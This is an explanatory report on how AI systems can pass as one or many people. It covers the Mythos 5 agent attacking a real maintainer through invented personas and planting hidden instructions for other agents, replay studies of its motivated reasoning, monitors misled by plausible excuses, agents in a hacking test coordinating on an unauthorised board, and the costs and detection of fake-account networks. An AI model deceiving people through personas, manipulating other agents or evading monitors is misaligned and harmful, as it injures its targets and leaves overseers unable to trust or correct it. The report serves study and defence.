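In August, AISI said it was unsure how far the agent understood that it was acting against real people. The agent had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed that, its behaviour looks more like a serious mistake than a willingness to harm people.

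*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up study, tested this by replaying the incident. An agent on a long task periodically replaces the full record of its work with a summary to avoid running out of room. The researchers took a summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let Mythos 5 carry on or asked it about the situation. Another program simulated the internet's responses, so the replays could not affect anyone.

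After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 attempts.

Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, and its reasons were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason from the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Random mistakes would presumably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers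 call this *motivated reasoning*, because the errors favoured carrying on.

The maintainer in the replays really was simulated, so a model that suspected this would have been right, whatever the summary said. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it so often recognised the simulation. Using a simulated maintainer also makes it hard to say what Mythos 5 believed, in July or later. However, its answers changed with the evidence while its behaviour stayed the same, so a correct belief might not have stopped it. In many of the attacks, it never considered whether anyone would be harmed.

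Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but that may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment.

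Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The two sets of replays were set up differently, so their figures don't contradict each other, but both suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this behaviour. If so, the behaviour depends at least partly on training, and developers may be able to reduce it.

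Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October, the same day as AISI's study. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the company said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the attack in a separate incident during the company's own testing, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A bad excuse could mislead a monitor even if the model gives it sincerely.

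AISI said in August that it also wanted a review by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems and investigates incidents. By 23 October, AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR, which had not yet reported its findings.

### Tricking other AIs

Mythos 5 planted hidden instructions for other AI agents, which are unlikely to check a suspicious request with head office.

*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested whether tricks that work on people also work on AI agents. In one experiment, an agent had agreed to help another with a limited task, such as checking a document. The second agent later asked for something the user had not permitted, such as publishing the document. The first agent complied 43.3 per cent of the time. When it was also reminded that it had agreed to help and told that it should follow through, a technique salespeople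 have long used on customers, it complied 96.7 per cent of the time. The experiment used one small model and fictional tasks, so larger models may resist better.

Apparent agreement between sources had less effect. In a companion study, *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) had several publishers repeat a claim that rested on a single unsupported source. Agents already wrongly treated the claim as verified 75 per cent of the time when all the reports came from one publisher. With several publishers, the figure was 78.3 per cent, a difference too small to mean much. Demir began to doubt himself when a second account joined in, but he still tested the code.

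## What would an AI need in order to pass as many people at once?

The Mythos 5 agent needed only two invented people to make Demir doubt himself, because they seemed to be independent of each other.

An AI that pretends to be human may face any of three tasks. It may have to pass as some human, when nobody cares which one. It may have to pass as a particular human, such as a finance director whose staff know her. Or it may have to pass as many humans who seem independent of each other. Models can already pass as some human for a few minutes, but this is little evidence about whether they could do the other two tasks.

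### Passing as some human

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this test on several models. In the main studies, 284 people took part and each judge had five minutes, according to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they found the model more convincing than the real people. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

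GPT-4.5 did this well only when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. When they told it just that it was taking a Turing test, its score fell to 36 per cent. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but are not as good at working out what that takes. A person can write persona instructions for an AI, but an AI that decided by itself to deceive someone would have to come up with its own. The Mythos 5 agent did invent its own personas, so newer models may be better at this.

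Longer conversations don't seem to help judges much. In a repeat with 205 new participants and 15 minutes per game, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 scored 56 per cent, the same as in the original version. GPT-5 scored 59 per cent, which is lower than GPT-4.5's score, but they are different models.

Judges mostly made small talk, and took typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. University students did slightly better than people recruited online, perhaps because they could ask about life on campus. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a version of the test in Finnish, where researchers expected the language and culture to give the model away. In 36 games, the judges ended up right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With so few games, their true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds, but they clearly didn't find it easy to identify the model.

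These judges knew that one of the two was a machine. Most people online aren't checking, so passing as a person is easier for an AI outside the laboratory. But 15 minutes is a short time to pass, and the week-long romance-scam trial is a better guide to how long an AI might keep it up.

### Passing as a particular person

Imitating someone in front of their friends is harder, because friends know how that person talks. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages. In 13 of 20 rounds, a friend or colleague who chatted with both the researcher and the AI correctly picked the researcher. In another ten rounds, judges chose between the AI and a human friend, both imitating the researcher, and picked the AI in seven.

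Neither result is clearly different from chance. If the 20 rounds are typical, friends' true success rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 82 per cent. They might be unable to tell the AI from the real person, or they might spot it about four times out of five.

The rules also helped the impersonators. Each conversation lasted ten minutes at most and had a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The researchers set topics partly to prevent questions like "What did I give you for your last birthday?", which a suspicious friend would ask.

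Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a similar test, built on a decade of another volunteer's messages, in which imitations failed to fool the volunteer's acquaintances but did much better with strangers. In other research they cite, models received more than 500 survey answers from each of many people and tried to predict the same people's other answers. The correlation between the predictions and the real answers was only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

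An impostor doesn't always have to fool friends, though. Someone who has met the finance director twice may know her little better than a stranger would. A bigger difficulty is that the real person can object, as AP staff did after the false tweet. An AI can avoid this by inventing a person instead.

### Passing as many independent people

Imagine an online agent trying to convince a town council that 200 residents oppose a new swimming pool.

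Each fake resident needs a history, because a new account that has posted only about the pool will look suspicious. Their writing should also differ in more than spelling mistakes, with some sending three angry lines and others a page about drainage.

The agent would also have to store each persona's facts and look them up before every message, so that a retired nurse who mentioned her two sons in March doesn't say she is childless in June.

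Timing can also give personas away. Residents sleep and go to work. If all 200 letters arrive on the same afternoon, the council may wonder who organised them.

A councillor might also ring one of the residents. Models can generate voices and faces, but a resident on the phone also has to answer questions as they come. The fraudsters who deceived Arup's employee seem to have avoided this by preparing their video in advance. A persona can say it is too busy to talk, as real people often do, but it would be strange if all 200 said so.

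Coordination is the awkward part. The personas exist to push in the same direction, but nobody must notice that anyone is steering them.

LLMs already seem able to write a believable group conversation. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell real online discussions from ones in which an LLM had written every post. Their accuracy depended on which model was used, but the length of the discussion made no significant difference. At 16 posts, their accuracy was close to chance. However, they judged each discussion on its own, while a council could also look at what its residents had written before.

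### Synthetic survey respondents

Polling companies need answers from many separate people, and they already look for fakes. To test their defences, Westwood built an agent that fills in online questionnaires (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). Westwood chose the agent's goal and gave it the surveys.

For each attempt, the program randomly drew a persona's age, sex, race, education, income, state and politics, roughly in line with census figures. It recorded the persona's answers and took them into account in later ones. It also paused for about as long as someone with that education would need to read each question, moved the mouse as a person would, and typed letter by letter, with mistakes and corrections.

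The agent passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading properly. One question had instructions for humans to type 17 and for LLMs to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

The agent also hid how much it knew. Personas who hadn't finished high school named 30 per cent of state capitals correctly, compared with 95.5 per cent for those with postgraduate degrees. When Westwood asked for things that few people can do, such as reciting the Constitution word for word, the agent declined 97.7 per cent of the time. It took age into account too, answering as an 88-year-old with three children that it spent no time at their sports matches because they had grown up.

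As a group, the personas were less convincing. None of those under 30 owned a home, although plenty of real Americans that age do. On a measure of appetite for chaos, the model never agreed with two of the statements under any persona. The average score was 1.14 on a scale from 1 to 7, with very little variation. Westwood thinks the model's safety training was probably part of the reason, and points out that any one persona could be a pacifist, but 300 strangers wouldn't all be pacifists to the same degree. Westwood had not set out to reproduce the answers of the whole population, and could correct this uniformity with a small change to the instructions, but an operator has to notice a pattern to correct it.

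Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led in national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 people, so a one-point lead was about 16 people, and 17 extra answers for the other candidate would have reversed it. Westwood did not try this on a real poll. An attacker would also need accounts with the polling companies and would have to be selected for the right surveys.

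Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make this gap their main complaint in *Reply to Westwood*. They argue that completing a survey from a link is much easier than remaining undetected among a company's regular respondents. Companies such as Prolific keep track of each respondent's identity, devices and past behaviour, and look for odd patterns across all of them. The critics are right that Westwood didn't test whether an AI could get past these checks, though one of them works for Prolific and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. But Westwood says that much cruder bots already get into these companies' surveys, so the checks may work less well than the critics suggest.

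The study is therefore good evidence that a model can keep each of hundreds of personas consistent through one questionnaire, but much weaker evidence that hundreds of personas could last for months on a platform that compares them.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

University of Zurich researchers tested AI personas on people who didn't know they were in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. LLMs wrote well over a thousand comments for these accounts, sometimes posing as a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the reader's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

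Forum users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI's comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate, and that no user had suggested AI was writing them. The comparison with human comments was not randomised, since people choose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. The researchers also read each comment before posting it, so people helped keep the personas believable. Reddit later said it had detected many of the accounts.

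None of the users had agreed to take part. The forum forbids undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told its moderators only after they had finished. They also told the model, falsely, that the users had given informed consent. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The researchers later changed the design to use personalised arguments without going back to the committee. The moderators complained, Reddit threatened legal action, and the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher. The team decided not to publish, so other researchers can't check the results properly.

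The experiment is still one of the few tests of AI personas in ordinary conditions. It used many personas, but they didn't form a crowd because the accounts weren't meant to look like independent people who agreed with each other.

### Networks that AI companies have caught

People who run influence operations try to create crowds. In April 2025 Anthropic described a business that sold political influence to clients in several countries and used Claude to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when each one should comment, like or share. The operators kept a structured record of each persona to keep it consistent. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

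In a June 2025 report, OpenAI described an operation, probably from China, that it called Sneer Review. The operators used ChatGPT to write both posts and the replies to them, so that each post seemed to have started a discussion. OpenAI said it had stopped most of the operations in the report before they reached large audiences.

In both operations, people chose the goal and supplied the accounts. ChatGPT acted as an answer-only system, since its users did the posting. Claude was closer to an online agent, because it decided what the accounts did.

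Both companies could catch these operators because they could see what the operators asked their models to do. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computers leaves no such record with an AI company. So we can't learn from the reports how many networks exist, or whether the ones nobody caught were more successful.

### Swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), a group of 22 researchers that includes Bostrom, expect these networks to become much more capable. Their paper, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared aims while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions as they happen, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. The network that Anthropic found had some of these features, but people still ran it.

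Schroeder and colleagues worry particularly that a swarm could make it look as if everyone already agrees. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others hold it, which is somewhat reasonable. If a thousand people guess the weight of a cow, their mistakes tend to cancel out, and the average is often better than an expert's guess. But this works only if they guess independently. If one AI makes all thousand guesses, it may make the same mistake in each, and then the average will be no better than a single guess.

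Schroeder and colleagues compare such swarms with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff ran fake accounts during the 2016 American election. One per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the agency's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think the cost and slowness of human operators held the agency back, and that AI could remove those limits. That may be true, but writing more posts more quickly wouldn't help much if the same one per cent of users saw most of them.

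Daniel Thilo Schroeder, the lead author, and his co-authors describe the harms to democracy as conditional on how platforms are designed and moderated. Schroeder has also cautioned that it was still hard for a swarm to run for long without any human involvement.

AI agents can coordinate in large numbers for a short time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. People had set the test, but nobody had arranged for the agents to talk to each other, unlike on Moltbook, a social network that people built for AI agents.

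The agents didn't have to look like unrelated people, though, and the attack lasted only about three days. Their board also left investigators a huge record of who had worked with whom. A swarm whose members had to look unrelated would need to coordinate without leaving a record like that where a platform could find it.

### Simulated crowds

Researchers can't ethically release a swarm into a real forum, so some have simulated doing so. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with no human participants. LLMs played 200 ordinary users, with opinions based on those of real Reddit users, and another 80 AI agents argued against the majority view. After 50 rounds, opposition to capitalism had reached 35.2 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent without the 80 agents. Opposition to feminism had reached only 0.5 per cent, compared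 with zero.

In a simulated discussion of abortion, 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, while 40 did. But in a separate simulation with 50 ordinary users, a single agent whose posts they could all see raised opposition from 10.4 to 42.9 per cent. If real people behaved like this, showing everyone one persona's posts could matter more than adding dozens of personas.

Real people may be much harder to persuade than AI agents. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten AI agents discuss factual questions, again with no humans. When no agent argued for a false answer, 0.6 per cent of the agents ended up giving it. One agent that kept insisting on it raised this to 44.8 per cent of the others, and three raised it to 60.5 per cent. LLMs that give way so easily are doubtful substitutes for forum users. The result does suggest that an attacker trying to mislead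 other AIs might not need many agents, because the first one insisting on the false answer had a much larger effect than the next two combined.

### What the text would cost

AI companies charge for their models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 personas that each send 50 messages a day. For each message, the model reads 1,800 tokens, covering who the persona is, what it has said before and the conversation it is joining. It then writes 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. At $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the daily cost is:

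10,000 × 50 = 500,000 messages

500,000 × 1,800 = 900 million tokens read, costing $1,800

500,000 × 200 = 100 million tokens written, costing $1,000

The total cost is $2,800 a day, or about $1 million a year. Each message costs about half a cent, and each persona costs 28 cents a day. Longer memories would raise the cost most. If the model had to read ten times as much before each message, the total would be $19,000 a day.

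The total shows only that text is cheap to generate. It leaves out voice and video, any extra work the model does to plan what the personas should say, and the accounts, which have their own market prices. Paying for the text also doesn't ensure that anyone will read it.

### How platforms find accounts that work together

A good persona can look convincing by itself, so platforms and researchers compare accounts with each other. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) lists the main methods, which look for accounts that behave in unusually similar ways, act at the same times, post duplicate content, or form suspicious patterns in who shares whose posts.

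The swimming-pool campaign could fail any of these checks. Fifty residents might post within ten minutes of each other every evening, share the same article from an obscure website, or reply almost only to one another.

One dataset used to study coordination contains 11 million tweets from 1.2 million users during the 2019 British election. Earlier researchers had picked out the most influential users, measured how similar each pair was, and linked the most similar pairs. They treated groups of linked accounts as possibly coordinated. These links don't establish that any of the accounts were fake, because party activists coordinate too. Users also post similar things without any plan when a joke or a piece of news spreads. For example, 200 real residents who oppose a pool may all post on the night the council announces it.

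Coordination also doesn't guarantee influence. Di Marco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts did little to spread posts in the British data. The state-backed campaigns a platform had identified varied a lot, and some spread content as well as the best-connected accounts in the network would have. These figures measure how far posts could travel, not whether they changed anyone's mind.

LLMs make duplicate content much easier to avoid because they can word the same complaint in 200 ways. Schroeder and colleagues warn that realistic profile pictures, suitable slang and varied posting times can also get past detectors that look for coordinated accounts. But rewording a post doesn't change the phone number, device or internet address behind the account. The platform can see these and the public can't, so it can find a careful network more easily than outside researchers can.

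### Why independence gets harder to fake as numbers grow

Every pair of personas gives investigators another chance to find a connection, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of personas:

number of pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Two personas make one pair, 100 make 4,950, and 10,000 make about 50 million.

Suppose any two personas have a one in 5,000 chance (an invented figure) of sharing something revealing, such as a recovery phone number or the same odd mistake about the town. A network of 100 personas would have about one such link, so an investigator who found one persona would usually have no way to find the rest. A network of 10,000 would have about 10,000 links, or an average of two for each persona. If the links fell at random, about 80 per cent of the personas would be connected in a single group, and an investigator who found one persona in that group could follow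 the links to nearly 8,000 others.

Real users also share things by chance. A million real users make about 500 billion pairs, so even if only one pair in a million had something suspicious in common, there would be 500,000 innocent links. A platform therefore can't ban everyone who has a link to a fake account, and has to look for groups of accounts connected by several kinds of link.

An operator can also divide the personas into separate cells, each with its own devices, models and topics. A hundred cells of 100 would be much harder to find than one network of 10,000, if nothing connected them. But the operator would have to set up and maintain a hundred separate systems. The cells would also have to support the same cause, in some places at about the same time.

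Even personas with no direct links can look too similar on average, like Westwood's pacifists. Suppose 10 per cent of real users are online at a certain hour, but 12 per cent of an operator's personas are. Among 100 personas, that would be 12 online instead of the expected 10, which could easily be chance. Among 10,000, it would be 1,200 instead of 1,000, a gap of more than six times the typical random variation. This comparison helps only after a platform has a particular group to examine, such as the accounts that joined in the same month and all turned against the pool.

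An AI could pressure most targets with fewer than 10,000 personas. A handful of apparent strangers was enough to put pressure on the maintainer of XZ Utils, and a small council that rarely gets letters might reconsider its pool after receiving 20. At a rate of one link per 5,000 pairs, 20 personas would probably have no links between them, because they form only 190 pairs.

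## How hard is it to get accounts and pass identity checks?

An AI posing as even 20 people would need 20 accounts, and only an online agent could open them itself. Identity checks therefore matter mostly to such agents and to people who use an AI to help run fake accounts for their own goals. Most of the evidence on what fake accounts cost comes from markets that serve those people.

### Six kinds of check

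The table puts the main checks in rough order of strength.

| Check | What passing it proves | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Somebody can read messages sent to that address | A minute |
| Puzzle test | Somebody, or some program, solved a puzzle | Several seconds and some irritation |
| Phone number | Somebody can receive a text at that number | Seconds, for people who have a phone and don't mind sharing the number |
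| Face or document check | A camera saw what looked like a living face or a genuine document | A few minutes, and giving a company a picture of their face or passport |
| Bank-grade check | The bank has good reason to think it knows who the customer is | Minutes to days, plus paperwork |
| Appearance in person | A living person came, and seemed to match their documents | A journey, and perhaps half a day off work |

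Requiring an email address stops almost nobody, because anyone can open a new one for free. The Mythos 5 agent that argued with Demir used two accounts on GitHub, which doesn't ask new users for ID.

To pass puzzle tests, often called CAPTCHAs, visitors read distorted text or pick out the pictures with traffic lights. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 people solve about 14,000 of these puzzles, then compared their results with those of programs from earlier research. People took 9 to 15 seconds to read distorted text and got it right 50 to 84 per cent of the time. The best program took less than a second and was almost always right, so this kind of puzzle can be harder for people than for the programs it is meant to block. Many sites also check a visitor's browser and internet address, and these checks may now do more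 to stop automation than the puzzles do.

Face checks are harder to assess, because many of the figures come from the companies that sell the checks. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology independently tested 82 programs that try to tell a live face from an imitation, such as a photograph or a mask. Some programs were good at spotting two or three kinds of imitation, but none could spot them all. AI-made faces have improved a lot since then, and the detectors have presumably improved too, so the 2023 results are a poor guide to how well detectors catch fakes now.

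Banks have to check more than an applicant's face. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that American rules require banks to have procedures for forming a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity. Banks can compare an applicant's details with other records, and they keep monitoring the account after it opens. They also have more to lose from a mistake than social networks do. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its American anti-money-laundering controls.

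An AI with no body can't pass an in-person identity check itself. It would have to send a person, and a clerk would probably notice if the same man came in 200 times under different names. But the check doesn't stop a real person from passing honestly and then letting somebody else use the account.

### Can an AI agent pass the checks itself?

AISI's RepliBench (2025) tests skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include passing know-your-customer checks at a financial service and buying computing power from a cloud company. Researchers choose the goal, and the model acts as an online agent in a controlled setting. In the first results, published in April 2025, models struggled with the know-your-customer checks.

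Models then improved quickly on the benchmark as a whole. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The best models did better at getting money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. Getting either money or computing power can require passing identity checks, so models may have got better at those too, but the combined score doesn't show by how much.

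AISI cautions that its tasks are simpler than the real ones. An AI in the real world would also have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent steps, its chance of completing all four would be about 13 per cent. It could try again after a failure, but a bank that has just rejected a forged document is likely to check the next application more closely.

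The best newer evidence is the Mythos 5 agent's GitHub accounts, which show that a current model can get through the weaker checks on at least one large website without being told to. The agent didn't have to open a bank account or show a face, so the incident provides no evidence about the stronger checks.

### The price of a phone number

An agent that can't pass a phone check can pay someone else to pass it. Many platforms text a code to a phone number at sign-up, and a large market sells access to numbers that can receive one. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks daily prices in this market for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* paper that introduced the index.

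These are average prices for one verification, from University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, with data from July 2024 to July 2025:

| Country | Price | Platform | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
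| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to rules that require photo ID and to the cost of SIM cards, the small chips that link a phone to its number. A Japanese verification costs 49 times as much as a British one, so governments can apparently make fake accounts much more expensive.

But that helps only if buyers need a number from that country. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election, and most readers won't notice. On platforms like this, buyers can use numbers from the cheapest country, however strict the others are. WhatsApp and Telegram are different because other users can see the phone number. Across 61 national elections, average prices in the month before the vote rose by 15 per cent on WhatsApp and 12 per cent on Telegram, while the researchers found no link between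 elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence operations were buying local numbers. The price rises are consistent with that, but they don't show who was buying. A 15 per cent rise also adds only 15 cents to a one-dollar verification, which would hardly discourage anyone.

Some governments have tried to restrict the supply. In 2025 Britain passed a law against SIM farms, which are large collections of SIM cards that people use to register accounts in bulk. Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others. By September 2025 sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, but those operating from Russia kept offering numbers from other countries.

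### Forty thousand SIM cards

On 10 October 2025, police in Latvia raided a business that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries. They seized 40,000 SIM cards and 1,200 devices for running them. Investigators estimate that customers had used the service to create about 50 million accounts across more than 160 online services, according to the State Police of Latvia's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās*. That is about 1,250 accounts per seized card, though the business may have used and thrown away many other cards before the raid.

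Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports that authorities in Austria, Estonia and Latvia arrested seven suspects. None had been convicted at the time. Some fraudsters who used the phone numbers pretended to be a victim's son or daughter, claiming to be writing from a new phone after an emergency and to need money at once. Others called victims posing as police officers, then visited them with forged identification to collect cash.

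Police had linked at least 3,200 victims to the service, with losses of nearly €5 million, or about ten cents for each of the 50 million accounts. The true losses are surely higher, since many victims never report a fraud or are in countries that weren't part of the investigation. Even so, most of the accounts were probably never used to take money from anybody. Some may have been used to post spam or sell followers, and platforms may have removed many others before anyone could use them.

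The raid also shows how much physical work goes into an online identity. Lithuanian police raided another suspected network in the same month. Vilnius police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network* reports that officers had noticed unusually heavy use of prepaid SIM cards around certain phone masts, and that the suspects travelled around Europe buying cards. An AI without a body would depend on people to buy and transport the cards, and a single raid can cut off the supply to thousands of their customers. The Cambridge study's data end in July 2025, so it isn't clear from them whether the raids made phone numbers noticeably more expensive.

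### How many fakes do platforms remove?

Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that it had taken action against about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last three months of 2025. The quarterly total was 1.4 billion a year earlier and 687 million in the spring of 2025. These figures leave out the millions of sign-up attempts that Facebook blocks every day, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. They include some harmless accounts, such as a personal profile made for a pet.

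TikTok removed 147.7 million fake accounts in the same quarter, according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026), and 86.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to B360 Nepal's *TikTok releases Q1 2026 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The drop could mean people made fewer fakes or TikTok caught fewer.

Of the fake Facebook accounts that Meta caught, the company says its automated systems found 99.9 per cent before any user reported them. This percentage doesn't show how many fakes survive, because it would be the same if another 50 million had escaped everyone's notice.

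Meta's estimate of how many fake accounts are in use is a better guide to how many escape removal. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 5 per cent of Facebook's daily users worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, up from 4 per cent in the previous quarter. Facebook had about two billion daily users when Meta last published a count, so 5 per cent would be roughly 100 million fake accounts.

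Meta removed 1.1 billion fake accounts in a quarter, or about 12 million a day. If 100 million are active at any time, the average fake lasts roughly eight days before Meta removes it. Meta catches many within minutes of their creation, so others must last much longer than eight days. Someone who wanted long-lived personas would need to know how long those accounts last, but Meta doesn't publish that.

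Networks that try to pass as independent people are a tiny part of the total. Meta describes six that it disrupted in the first half of 2026, from Iran, Russia, China and Pakistan. Together they had about 1,450 Facebook accounts, an average of about 240 each. People may run small networks because large ones get caught, or Meta may find only pieces of larger ones.

### What a usable account costs

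Suppose the agent that opposes the swimming pool wants 200 Facebook accounts. Some accounts will fail at the start, and Facebook will remove others, so the advertised price is too low:

cost of a usable account = price ÷ share that survive

When the University of Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, more than 90 per cent of attempts worked with one large supplier, but only 21 per cent worked with another. If sellers charge the American average of $0.26 for every attempt, including failures, an account costs about $0.29 from the first supplier and $1.24 from the second. So 200 new accounts would cost between about $58 and $248.

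If the agent wants accounts with a year of history, though, it has to start with more than 200 and hope that enough of them last. The monthly removal rates in this table are invented, and each account starts at $0.29:

| Removed each month | Left after a year | Cost per surviving account | Cost of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 28 per cent | $1 | about $200 |
| 30 per cent | 1.4 per cent | $21 | about $4,200 |
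| 50 per cent | 1 in 4,096 | $1,180 | about $237,000 |
| 70 per cent | 1 in 1.9 million | $544,000 | about $109 million |

A platform can therefore hinder this plan far more by removing accounts faster than a government can by making phone numbers more expensive. Raising the price of a verification from the American level to the Japanese one would multiply the cost of every row by 19, while raising monthly removals from 10 to 50 per cent would multiply it by more than 1,000.

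The table probably exaggerates the cost at high removal rates. It assumes that every account faces the same risk of removal each month, but an account that survives its first month is probably more convincing than the ones that didn't, and so more likely to survive the second. An operator can also learn from each removal. At low removal rates, the account itself adds little to the budget compared with the writing, which would cost about $100 a year for a busy persona.

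An account's age also doesn't matter for some purposes. A fraudster who poses as somebody's daughter needs the account only for an afternoon, and can buy a new one for the next victim. Removing half of all fake accounts each month would barely affect that fraud, but would ruin a campaign that relied on fake neighbours with year-old accounts.

### Why counting accounts misleads

In early 2026, Moltbook claimed that 1.5 million AI agents had joined its social network. The agents posted, commented and voted, and some discussed how to speak privately. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

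The security company Wiz then found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone on the internet. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Moltbook hadn't limited how many agents one person could register, so a simple program could have added millions more. The site's own count had passed 1.6 million by the time Fortune (2026) covered the story in February.

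Moltbook also had no way of checking that its agents were AIs, so a person could post as an agent. Wiz concluded that the network was largely people running fleets of bots. That probably goes too far, because the number of owners doesn't show how much the agents did without instructions. Someone who set up 88 agents may have dictated every post or left them to run on their own. Still, the membership figure doesn't show how many agents were independent, or how many people had decided what the agents should do.

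*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines a public registry meant to help AI agents decide which strangers to deal with, and finds that most of the registered identities never became active. On Ethereum, one of three blockchains (shared public ledgers) in the study, 53 per cent of registered identities lacked the link that should lead to the agent's details. The registry also publishes ratings. After the researchers discarded feedback they didn't consider valid, between 15.8 and 86.8 per cent of the rated agents had no feedback left, depending on the blockchain.

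A town council that receives 200 emails objecting to a swimming pool has much the same problem as Moltbook's visitors. It can count the email addresses, but it can't tell from that count how many residents object.

### Proving that there is one person per account

Proof of personhood would let the council count people. The best-known proposal is *Personhood credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig, Jain and 29 others from AI companies, universities and civil society groups. It requires that an issuer give each person only one credential, and that nobody be able to use the credentials to trace what a person does online, even if the issuer and the websites work together.

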